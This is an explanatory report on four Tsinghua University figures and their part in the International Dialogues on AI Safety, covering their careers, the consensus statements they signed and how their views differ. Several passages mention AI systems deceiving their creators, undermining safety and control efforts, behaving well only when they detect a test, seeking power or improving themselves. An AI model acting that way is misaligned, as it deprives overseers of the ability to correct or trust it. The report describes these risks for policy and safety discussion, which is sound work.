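# Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Fu Ying: Tsinghua University's part in the international dialogue on AI safety

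## Who are the four, and why are they all at Tsinghua?

Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is one of China's top universities for science and engineering. Four of its senior figures are the best-known Chinese participants in international talks on the dangers of advanced AI. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the College of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, heads the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, founded the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). All four have signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and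 Western scientists that Yao and Zhang helped start in October 2023.

In these talks, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misuse is a separate worry because the user still controls the system, as when someone gets a chatbot's help in making a pathogen. Yao and Xue co-authored "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that raises both worries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the article's warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

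An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI and, in some countries, tests models for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Their tests cover, among other things, biological and hacking abilities that could help an attacker. According to Singer and colleagues, ten jurisdictions had launched an institute by February 2025. Canada, France and India formed theirs as networks of existing organisations rather than as new agencies. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is also a network of existing organisations.

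Track 2 dialogue is diplomacy conducted by scholars and former officials instead of serving ones. Participants from two countries try out ideas that their governments may not be ready to discuss, then report back informally at home. According to CISS, the Chinese members at one such meeting with an American delegation included a former deputy governor of the central bank, a former vice chairman of the securities regulator and a former deputy director of the defence ministry's office for military cooperation. No one at the meeting could commit a government to anything, but several participants would have known whom in government to contact afterwards.

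### Four careers

Yao has the highest scientific standing of the four. He has doctorates in physics from Harvard and in computer science from the University of Illinois, and he taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and he remains the only winner from China. I-AIIG's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists his fields as cryptography and quantum computing. Most of its long publication list is theory, such as how many steps a computation needs and how two parties can compute something together without revealing their secrets. The entries on language models are recent, and many concern mathematical reasoning and automated proof. Like some of the people who disagree with him about AI risk, Yao is an eminent theorist who came to modern AI late.

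Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. He founded the "Yao Class", an elite undergraduate programme in computer science, in 2005, IIIS in 2011, and a second elite programme, in AI, in 2019. Between 2018 and 2020 he also set up four research institutes, including the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which later became a partner in the safety dialogues. Tsinghua added the College of AI in April 2024 and put Yao in charge of it. He was still dean of both IIIS and the College of AI in June 2026, according to IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

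Yao's access to government comes more from prestige than from office. President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter, but Singer and colleagues name no official advisory post. His former students are probably a more durable source of influence. They founded companies such as Megvii, which makes AI software, and Pony.ai, which makes self-driving vehicles. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad* put the peak value of his students' start-ups at more than 12 billion US dollars.

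Zhang comes from industry. He spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran its Asian research laboratory and chaired Microsoft China, and then served as president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019. His research was in digital video. AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists seats on the boards of four public companies and the chairmanship of Apollo, an alliance of more than 200 partners around an open platform for autonomous driving. No one else in the group has such commercial ties. These ties give him knowledge the others lack about how companies build and sell AI, and a stake in how governments regulate it.

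Of the four, Zhang has the weakest documented connection to the Chinese state, and part of the reason may be that China honours him as a foreigner. He is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and in June 2025 the government gave him its Friendship Award, which AIR (2025) describes as the highest distinction for foreign experts. The South China Morning Post, which calls him a Chinese-American scientist, reported in 2024 that he had joined an AI committee of the World Internet Conference. China's internet regulator approves of the committee, but it has about 170 members, so membership is weak evidence of access to the government. AIR gave his title as "dean" in 2025, while the IIIS notice of June 2026 lists him as "founding dean", so it is unclear whether he still runs the institute from day to day.

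Xue has the most formal access. He has been at Tsinghua since at least 2000, and from then until 2018 he was associate dean, executive associate dean and then dean of its school of public policy. He now holds a distinguished professorship, heads I-AIIG, and is dean of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme. A biography for a 2026 conference at the University of Hong Kong gives his government post as Counsellor of the State Council, which makes him an outside adviser to China's cabinet. According to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), he also directs the national expert committee on AI governance and sits on a science advisory board of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

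Fu's expertise is in diplomacy. She joined the foreign ministry in 1978, served with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992, and was ambassador to the Philippines, to Australia (2004 to 2007) and to the United Kingdom (2007 to 2009). As vice minister from 2009 to 2013, she handled first European and then Asian affairs. Singer and colleagues rank her among the most senior women in the ministry's history. She then joined the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired its foreign affairs committee and was its spokesperson until 2018. Her term as the committee's vice-chairperson ended in 2023, according to the Paris Peace Forum.

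Fu's present position at CISS is unclear because the centre's own pages conflict. CISS's *FU Ying* calls her founding chairperson, and still lists her expired parliamentary post as current. CISS's *DA Wei* names the international relations scholar Da Wei as director, but an October 2026 notice in CISS's *Events Exchanges* calls Fu "Director" in reporting that she led a Chinese delegation to a conference on the Arctic. Most likely, Da manages the centre and Fu remains its founder and most senior public face. She has real access to government through the colleagues she has made over four decades, though outsiders cannot measure how much.

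### Principles and norms before 2023

Xue and Fu were already engaged with AI safety before Bletchley Park. In 2019 Fu led the drafting of a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. Singer and colleagues translate "safe" as "safe/secure", because the Chinese term, *anquan*, covers both meanings. A Chinese document that calls for AI *anquan* may be about accidents, hostile attack, politically unwelcome content, or all of them, so readers who see only the English word "safety" can easily think there is more agreement than there is. "Controllable" is less ambiguous, though in 2019 it did not necessarily refer to what researchers now mean by loss of control.

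In 2021 an expert committee chaired by Xue, which advised the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". These norms are more explicit, and include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". According to Singer and colleagues, concern about catastrophic risk had circulated among Chinese technical experts since the late 2010s, and this was the first time it appeared significantly in policy. The committee appears to be the one that Xue still directed in July 2026, under a slightly different English name.

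It is unclear how much the phrase mattered in practice, because the regulations that China adopted around the same time dealt with other things. A 2021 rule covered recommendation algorithms, and a 2022 rule required conspicuous labels on synthetic media. Singer and colleagues judge that the authorities' immediate priority was to keep AI output from disturbing the country's managed information environment. Xue himself gives principles a modest place in the system. At a public meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders asked him what China does to regulate AI risks. In the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue describes principles as guidelines. He then turns to the laws on personal information, data and cybersecurity that form the legal framework, and to the narrower regulations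 that respond to each new technology.

The 2021 norms therefore show that calling for human control was acceptable in an official Chinese document, but not that anyone had to act on it. They are still relevant to the common suspicion that Chinese talk of AI risk repeats Western talk for foreign audiences. Singer and colleagues present CnAISDA as an example of ideas that originated internationally spreading into a different political system, but allow that similar ideas were also growing inside China. The dates support the latter point. Fu's principles came out four years before the first IDAIS meeting, and the committee's norms two years before it.

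### Why Tsinghua

Yao came to Tsinghua from Princeton, Zhang from business and Fu from government. Only Xue came up through a long career in the university's ordinary academic ranks. Part of what the university offered each of them was an institute to lead, with staff, a name and the means to host visitors.

The rest of the explanation is how policy advice works in China. Singer and colleagues describe academics there as among the main people who bring ideas into policy. They supply technical knowledge and information about what other countries do, and many advise senior Communist Party leaders directly. Chinese professors rely on this advisory role much more than American professors, who can also testify to Congress, write for a newspaper or join a pressure group. Tsinghua is unusually well connected to the leaders its professors advise. For example, China's vice president, Han Zheng, gave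 the opening speech at the World Peace Forum that the university held with a foreign affairs institute in July 2026, the Australian news agency AAP reported.

That closeness limits the university's independence. University presidents in China are generally party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national goals. A scholar at Tsinghua can promote an idea that the leadership has not yet adopted, but seems much less likely to campaign publicly against a policy it has settled on.

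The university's other asset is its foreign ties. Tsinghua began with American educational influences and has kept up partnerships abroad ever since. Around 80 percent of the students in the Schwarzman programme that Xue leads come from outside China. I-AIIG, which the university approved in April 2020, counts Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the Technical University of Munich among its partners, according to its *Overview*. CISS has held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security for years. When the British government and Western scientists looked for Chinese counterparts in 2023, Tsinghua already had people with experience of such meetings.

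Tsinghua also trains many of the people who build Chinese AI. The Wire China (2026) calls the university one of the main drivers of China's AI talent boom and the institution behind Zhipu AI, which develops large language models. In 2024 Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist, signed an IDAIS statement warning of AI's risks. This overlap between building AI and warning about it seems to be both a conflict of interest and the reason the warnings have a chance of reaching developers.

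Other Chinese institutions also take part in the dialogue. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first three IDAIS statements and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Other signatories came from Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But no other Chinese institution has brought together a Turing laureate, a former technology executive, a State Council adviser and a former vice minister.

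The four institutes are separate, but their people know each other. Yao chairs I-AIIG's academic committee. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* also lists Zhang and Stuart Russell as members. Russell is the Berkeley computer scientist who convened the first IDAIS meeting with Yao, Zhang and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. One of I-AIIG's vice deans is also deputy director of CISS. Xue spoke at a seminar for a book by Fu in February 2021, according to CISS's *Seeing the world" with Ambassador Fu Ying* (2021). In July 2026 IIIS, I-AIIG and CISS, but not AIR, jointly hosted a closed-door CnAISDA discussion in Shanghai. Yao gave the opening remarks and Xue gave a talk, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

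### What "Tsinghua's voice" can mean

Tsinghua as a whole has made no known statement on frontier AI or loss of control, so these views can't be assumed to be the university's position. Its university-wide AI policy is a set of guiding principles for teaching, coursework and theses, released in late 2025. Tsinghua presents them as its first comprehensive framework for AI on campus. They take a "proactive yet prudent" stance and set red lines for students and teachers.

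Tsinghua, as an institution, is a founding member of CnAISDA. In July 2025 its representatives and those of three other bodies presented a framework of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, as Wang (2025) reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, but only the companies made commitments. A year later the university announced on its news page the launch of an AI safety hub named Qingzhi. This suggests that the administration is comfortable with the subject and willing to lend its name to organised work on it. However, membership of a network falls well short of endorsing a demand that governments ban certain kinds of AI system.

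Individuals signed the IDAIS statements, where such demands appear. The IDAIS website lists Tsinghua posts beneath the names of Yao, Zhang and Xue, as is usual for academics, and gives no affiliation for Fu. "Tsinghua's voice" is therefore shorthand for four people who hold posts at one university and commit only themselves. A university under party leadership would be unlikely to keep four such prominent people in their posts if what they signed gave serious offence, so a foreign reader can infer at most that the leadership tolerates it. Evidence that the leadership agrees with them would have to come from what the government has done.

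## What have they signed together, and what does it ask for?

IDAIS has met five times since October 2023, and each meeting has ended in a consensus statement that the participants draft together and sign as individuals. The original conveners, Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell, still attended the fifth meeting, but other people organise the series. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, ran the first meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now supports the series and brings in partners such as the Berggruen Institute in Venice and Yao's Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, though employees of Anthropic,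 Zhipu AI and ByteDance have signed statements.

The scientists spent the first day of the two-day Beijing meeting in March 2024 discussing safety research and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' own description and it names no official, so it shows little more than that officials were willing to listen. In Venice the audience included policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed. In Shanghai the scientists again met Chinese officials and company executives.

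It is unclear who writes the first draft. According to IIIS, participants drafted and signed the London text in three days. The text contains well over a thousand words of detailed recommendations, so the organisers probably arrive with at least an outline.

### Who signed what

| | Oxford, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Venice, Sept 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
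| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Signed | Signed | Sources conflict | Signed | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Not on list | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Fu Ying | Not on list | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |

More than 20 people came to the first meeting, Tsinghua AIR reported, but only some of them signed. Xue and Fu joined the Venice discussions remotely, and both are on the list of signatories. Zhang attended in person, and the headline of Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) credits the meeting's main message to him, Yao and Bengio. But the list that IDAIS published does not include him. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* tags him as a Venice signatory, but it also tags the computer scientist Dawn Song, who is missing from the list too, so the tags are weak evidence. Zhang clearly supported the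 message, but it is unclear whether he signed it.

### Oxford to Shanghai, 2023 to 2025

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released a short statement just before the Bletchley Park summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text. The signatories thought that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades", through misuse or because systems escape human control. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require frontier model developers to undergo outside audits. They also wanted red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their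 AI research budgets on safety.

Five months after the Oxford statement, the Beijing signatories specified the red lines that the Oxford signatories had not. Theirs was the first statement that all four Tsinghua figures signed. Today in the Markets quotes much of the wording. No AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", or act to "unduly increase its power and influence". None should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or independently carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The remaining red line forbids systems that deceive their creators. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the signatories considered catastrophic or existential risk possible "within our lifetimes".

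These lines are clearer than anything in the Oxford text, but their meaning depends mostly on the qualifying words. An engineer can't test for "unduly" or "substantially" until someone sets a measure. The line on self-improvement also permits a good deal, since a company that uses AI to build better AI can say that its staff approved and assisted.

The Venice signatories tried to build institutions around the red lines. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute called the result the most substantive consensus so far. The institute co-hosted the meeting, so the praise is not impartial, but the statement does contain far more institutional mechanisms than the two before it.

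These arrangements include what the signatories call a safety assurance framework. Governments would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. The signatories wanted this extra step because tests can reveal dangers but give too rough an understanding of a model to guarantee its safety. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and a government could require outside experts to approve the safety case before training continued. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

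The Venice text also covers emergencies. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and plan for the worst incidents. Countries could enforce the rules by, for example, closing their markets to countries that did not comply.

None of this works between rivals unless each can check what the other is doing. The signatories therefore asked for research into verification, meaning ways for a state to confirm a developer's safety claims, and eventually another state's, without exposing secrets. They mention independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips. Many governments and charities would fund the research jointly, to keep it independent. The signatories also wanted countries to keep cooperation on safety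 separate from their competition over AI capabilities. That may be the hardest request to meet, because a method that makes a model more controllable can also make it more useful.

By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories were warning that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". Singer and colleagues describe the kind of evidence behind such claims, namely reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of systems that deceived people to reach a goal, pretended to agree with human values or got around oversight. Deception weakens the Venice scheme in particular, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can stay below an early-warning threshold.

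The Shanghai signatories asked for rigorous evaluation and monitoring before and after release, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design. "Verifiable" is the important addition to the Beijing list, because a rule against AI systems seeking power is of little use in an agreement between states if inspectors can't establish that a system has broken it. Two signatories were from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, so the text had some support from people close to government.

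### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was mainly about people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories argued that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs and raises the damage a skilled attacker can do, so abilities that only states used to have are coming within reach of criminal groups and individuals. They considered cyberattacks the most urgent threat, with biological misuse following more slowly. They said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

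On cyberattacks, the main proposal is for governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for models' hacking ability. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer would have to delay making it widely available. The delay, which could be temporary, would give validated defenders, such as those who maintain important software, early access to the model so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers got the same help. After release, developers of the most capable models would verify users' identities and watch for misuse, with safeguards for privacy.

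The signatories wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to fix these thresholds. Voluntary commitments are weakest when a company has a strong model to release, because delaying it would lose business to any competitor that doesn't delay. A legal duty on all companies would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country. But the signatories did not propose any threshold values or explain what kind of compact they meant. It could be a treaty, a set of matching national laws, or contracts between governments and companies. A treaty between the United States and China would be by far the hardest of these to get.

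The signatories treat open-weight models separately, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter them. Identity checks and monitoring depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so they stop working once people can download it. Users can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The signatories point out that such a release is irreversible, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. For cyber abilities, they emphasize testing models and delaying release. For biology, they recommend filtering the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which they describe as one of the few measures available but not a lasting solution on its own.

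The signatories do not ask for a ban on open-weight models, a subject on which the four Tsinghua figures disagree. For closed models, they want stronger refusals, identity checks and targeted monitoring against biological misuse. They also want official evaluators to get early access to models that might give significant biological help, under a graded system similar to the safety levels that laboratories use, so that developers do not make the decision alone. They recommend that governments protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, modernise old software and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

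The English and official Chinese versions differ in places. In English, the signatories write that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, probably because of a translator's slip. Neither version includes a calculation to support its figures, so they should not be treated as estimates.

### The London forecast

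In the London statement, the signatories forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to some state-level cyberattack abilities "within the next year". They also thought significant damage was likely in that time. The year runs to April 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast fully.

The signatories said the attacks were "already upon us" and some damage had become likely because preparation had lagged. They based this on their claim that some frontier systems could already do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. If that is right, the forecast depends mainly on how quickly such systems reach people with few resources.

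More attacks would not be enough to confirm the claim about state-level abilities, because people don't usually call a capability state-level if ordinary precautions can stop the attack. The text gives examples of attacks that used to need a well-resourced attacker, such as shutting down hospitals, water supplies or power grids. If a small group with little expertise used AI to do one of these before April 2027, the forecast would have come true. If nobody did, the signatories could still say that they had predicted access and not use, since someone may have an ability for months before anyone sees it in an attack. The forecast is therefore hard to refute, especially as it mentions only "certain" state-level capabilities and does not say which.

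The remedies also depend on how attackers get access. People with few resources might use open models or buy illegally resold access to closed ones. Identity checks might reduce the resale but would do nothing about open models, for which the London signatories had the fewest tools to offer.

### AI safety as a "global public good"

The title of the Venice statement calls AI safety a global public good. To economists, a public good is something, such as a stable climate, that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop them from using. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI: a company bears the cost of making its model safer while everyone shares the benefit, so each company and each country is tempted to leave the expense to others. If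 that is right, there is a case for public money and international agreements.

Xue may have brought this idea into the dialogues. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions released a report titled "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Singer and colleagues name him as its lead drafter. Two months later, he and Fu signed a statement with that phrase in its title.

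However, the phrase is older than the report. "AI safety is a global public good" appears in the Oxford text of October 2023, which Yao and Zhang signed but Xue and Fu did not. The order of events doesn't show whether the idea went from the first dialogue into the Chinese report and then back into the third dialogue, or came into each text separately from climate and health policy, where it has been common for decades.

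In the Chinese version of the Oxford statement, safety is *quanqiu de gongtong liyi*, roughly "the common interest of the world". In the Venice version it is *quanqiu gonggong chanpin*, the economists' term for a global public good. The Chinese text therefore became more precise after the July report came out. The report could be the reason, though a more careful translator could also explain the change.

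The two documents also use the phrase differently. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the July report treats safety as one part of governance, alongside reliability and fairness, and the good that countries share is mostly knowledge of how to govern. In the Venice document, the shared good is technical, consisting of safety measures and verification methods to guard against catastrophe. If the Venice drafters borrowed from the report, they borrowed little beyond the phrase. Xue's role as the report's lead drafter is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on Singer and colleagues' account. The citation in Blomquist and colleagues names eight authors before "et al.", and Xue is not among them.

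The phrase also has a practical weakness. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility must not make the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems less accountable. The London signatories partly avoided this problem by naming the United States and China.

### Vague, and binding on nobody?

Critics can fairly object that the statements bind nobody, since no signatory could commit a government and few could commit even an employer. The complaint that the statements are vague is reasonable for Venice but much less so for London. Futurism found that the Venice text said plenty about what governments should do but little about what the risks were or how they would arise. In London, the signatories named two kinds of attack, explained how AI makes each easier and put a date on one of them.

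Some demands have become more specific over time. In Oxford the signatories asked for outside audits of frontier models. In Venice they expanded this to thresholds, safety cases and expert approval, and in London they asked for delayed release of models with a particular kind of ability. Their demands on open models also became more specific, moving from registering copies to measures that a developer has to take before releasing anything.

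The legal force of the demands has changed less than the London text's reference to a compact suggests. The Oxford signatories already wanted mandatory registration and audits. The London text adds a legal trigger for delaying a release but no longer mentions a general register of models.

Other demands have become weaker. The Oxford figure of one third of research budgets became "a significant fraction" of global spending in Venice, and the London text gives no figure. The London text also omits the demand to shut down a system and all its copies. That demand was never practical for models that anyone can download, as the London signatories implicitly accept when they call such releases irreversible. Thresholds have been central to the proposals since Venice, but neither the Venice text nor the London one gives a value for any of them, so a government adopting the scheme would still have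 to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

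## Do the four hold the same views?

All four have warned, alone or in joint statements, that people could lose control of advanced AI. But they explain the danger differently and favour different remedies. Yao is troubled that nobody can prove a powerful model safe. Xue thinks governments act too slowly and with too little coordination. Fu fears what will happen if the United States and China use AI against each other. Zhang's clearest commitments, several of which concern the duties of companies, are in documents he signed with others.

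### Yao and Zhang on the danger

In July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao told the Chinese news service Yicai that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, was arriving faster than expected. Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, paraphrases him as saying that safety is so pressing because AGI, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees.

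Yao's own field has many such guarantees. Someone who designs a sorting algorithm can prove that it always puts a list in order within a certain number of steps. A cryptographer can often prove that breaking a code is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem. Engineers train a language model on data instead of writing its behaviour step by step. They then test the model, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to try.

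A month earlier Yao had given a reason to distrust the tests as well. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, so its selection of Chinese quotations favours alarming ones.

Yao's best-known warning dates from the 2024 conference in Shanghai. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying that people had suddenly found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the cause could be either the nature of the computer or malicious people. People often quote only "eliminated", which leaves out the condition that we do nothing. In 2025 he made a hopeful prediction with a similar condition, telling Yicai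 that people everywhere could live better lives as long as they governed AI safety well. He gave no probability or date in either year, and in the Yicai interview he attributed to "several experts" the argument that smarter-than-human AI would be hard to control.

Zhang was among the Chinese signatories of a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. It places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has since signed statements that make heavy demands on companies, beginning with the Oxford statement. In September 2025 he signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters want every provider of advanced AI to be "accountable to shared thresholds" and want those thresholds robustly enforced.

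Zhang's signatures are slightly better evidence of his views than a professor's would be, because he sits on company boards and might bear some of the cost of the rules. His share would probably be small, though, since the rules would fall mainly on the few firms that train frontier models. A company that only builds products on those models would be less affected.

### Xue on governing it

Xue gave his fullest recent account of his views on AI risk in July 2026, in a *People's Daily* interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology. The *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper. He sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, and said people must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He was especially worried about AI that continuously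 improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could know how capable it would become, and he called this "a stage that must be avoided".

Xue also mentioned that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement again instead of answering. The interview is therefore good evidence that he takes loss of control seriously, but weak evidence that he would support a pause.

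Xue's idea of human control is also wider than Yao's. He worries about people handing their thinking over to machines, and about society letting AI companies decide its direction. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes a similar breadth in an essay that the party's leading theoretical journal published that month, where human control seems to include preserving human judgement and power. It contrasts this with the Western focus on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI system could be perfectly obedient and still cause the harm Xue describes, so "human control" may mean different things in the two men's remarks.

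On 30 April 2026, three months before that interview, Xue had joined a panel on existential risk on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it, and the other speakers were Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Sanders asked whether the world had come together against the threat from AI as it had against nuclear war and pandemics. According to I-AIIG's published transcript, Xue answered that it had tried, but that the efforts were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, governance that moves more slowly than the technology, and geopolitics.

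I-AIIG presented the event as a joint warning about existential risk, but in the transcript Xue talks about governance and never mentions extinction. Zeng was much blunter. MIRI reports that he told the panel scientists had neither the evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

Xue made the practical proposal to Sanders that China and the United States develop safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols together, and help poorer countries gain access to AI. He also wanted to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries, arguing that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries ahead. I find this the weakest part of his case, because in July he told the *People's Daily* that perhaps only China and the United States currently have the resources to develop the largest models, which is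 roughly why people call it a two-country race.

His tone about the United States also changed with the audience. In Washington he spoke of mutual interests, but in the *People's Daily* he said there was little reason to expect more from the Americans at present, and that this made China's leadership all the more important.

On regulation, Xue favours what he calls agile governance, in which governments act quickly even if the rules have holes, and fix them later. He wants them to work with companies instead of trying to catch them out, and to avoid heavy punishment where a nudge is enough, except when there is a clear danger to the public. This approach is sensible when mistakes can be corrected. It fits badly with the risks he calls most concerning, because nobody can recall a published model, and people may be unable to regain control of a system once they have lost it. His exception for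 clear dangers may be meant to cover such cases. He signed the red lines call, so he evidently accepts some fixed prohibitions, but he has not explained in these remarks where learning by doing should stop.

### Fu on rivalry

Fu set out her position in February 2025, at a side event before the AI summit in Paris and in an opinion article soon afterwards. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she describes two levels of concern in China, about AI applications already in use and about future risks, and adds geopolitical interference as a third. Her reasoning goes back to 2019, when Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked her how the Chinese saw AI safety. She replied that if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity, they should be able to keep AI under control, but that if they stayed at odds and used advanced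 AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

In this account, loss of control depends on politics as well as engineering. The lack of guarantees that Yao describes would be a problem even in a world with one government. Fu worries that two rivals will give up precautions they would otherwise take, or refuse to share what they know about the dangers.

Fu Ying's appeal to keep politics out of safety is itself political. She blames "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" for the bad atmosphere and names no Chinese action that might have contributed. An American official who thinks the restrictions protect national security would be unlikely to accept her account as a neutral starting point.

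Fu was also pessimistic. "Realistically, many are not optimistic about US-China AI collaboration," she told the Paris meeting, according to the South China Morning Post. That judgement is now partly out of date. In Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to launch government talks on AI (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In September, amid fierce competition and American accusations of AI theft, the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety, and a system was proposed for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). This gives some support to Fu's claim that countries can cooperate on safety without first settling their other disputes, though talks are far from a binding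 agreement.

### Fu against Bengio on open models

The clearest disagreement between one of the four and a Western co-signatory came at the same Paris event. Fu shared the stage with Bengio, who had just led the first full *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by 96 experts. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which was around 400 pages long. The BBC called the exchanges heated, while Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls the discussion lively and records that she praised a passage of the report as thought-provoking. The two accounts match on what Fu and Bengio said about open-source models.

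Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can find problems and fix them quickly. She accepted that it carries risks but worried more about the secrecy of the large companies whose models outsiders cannot inspect. She also said that open development suits a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that, from a safety point of view, problems were easier to spot in the open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

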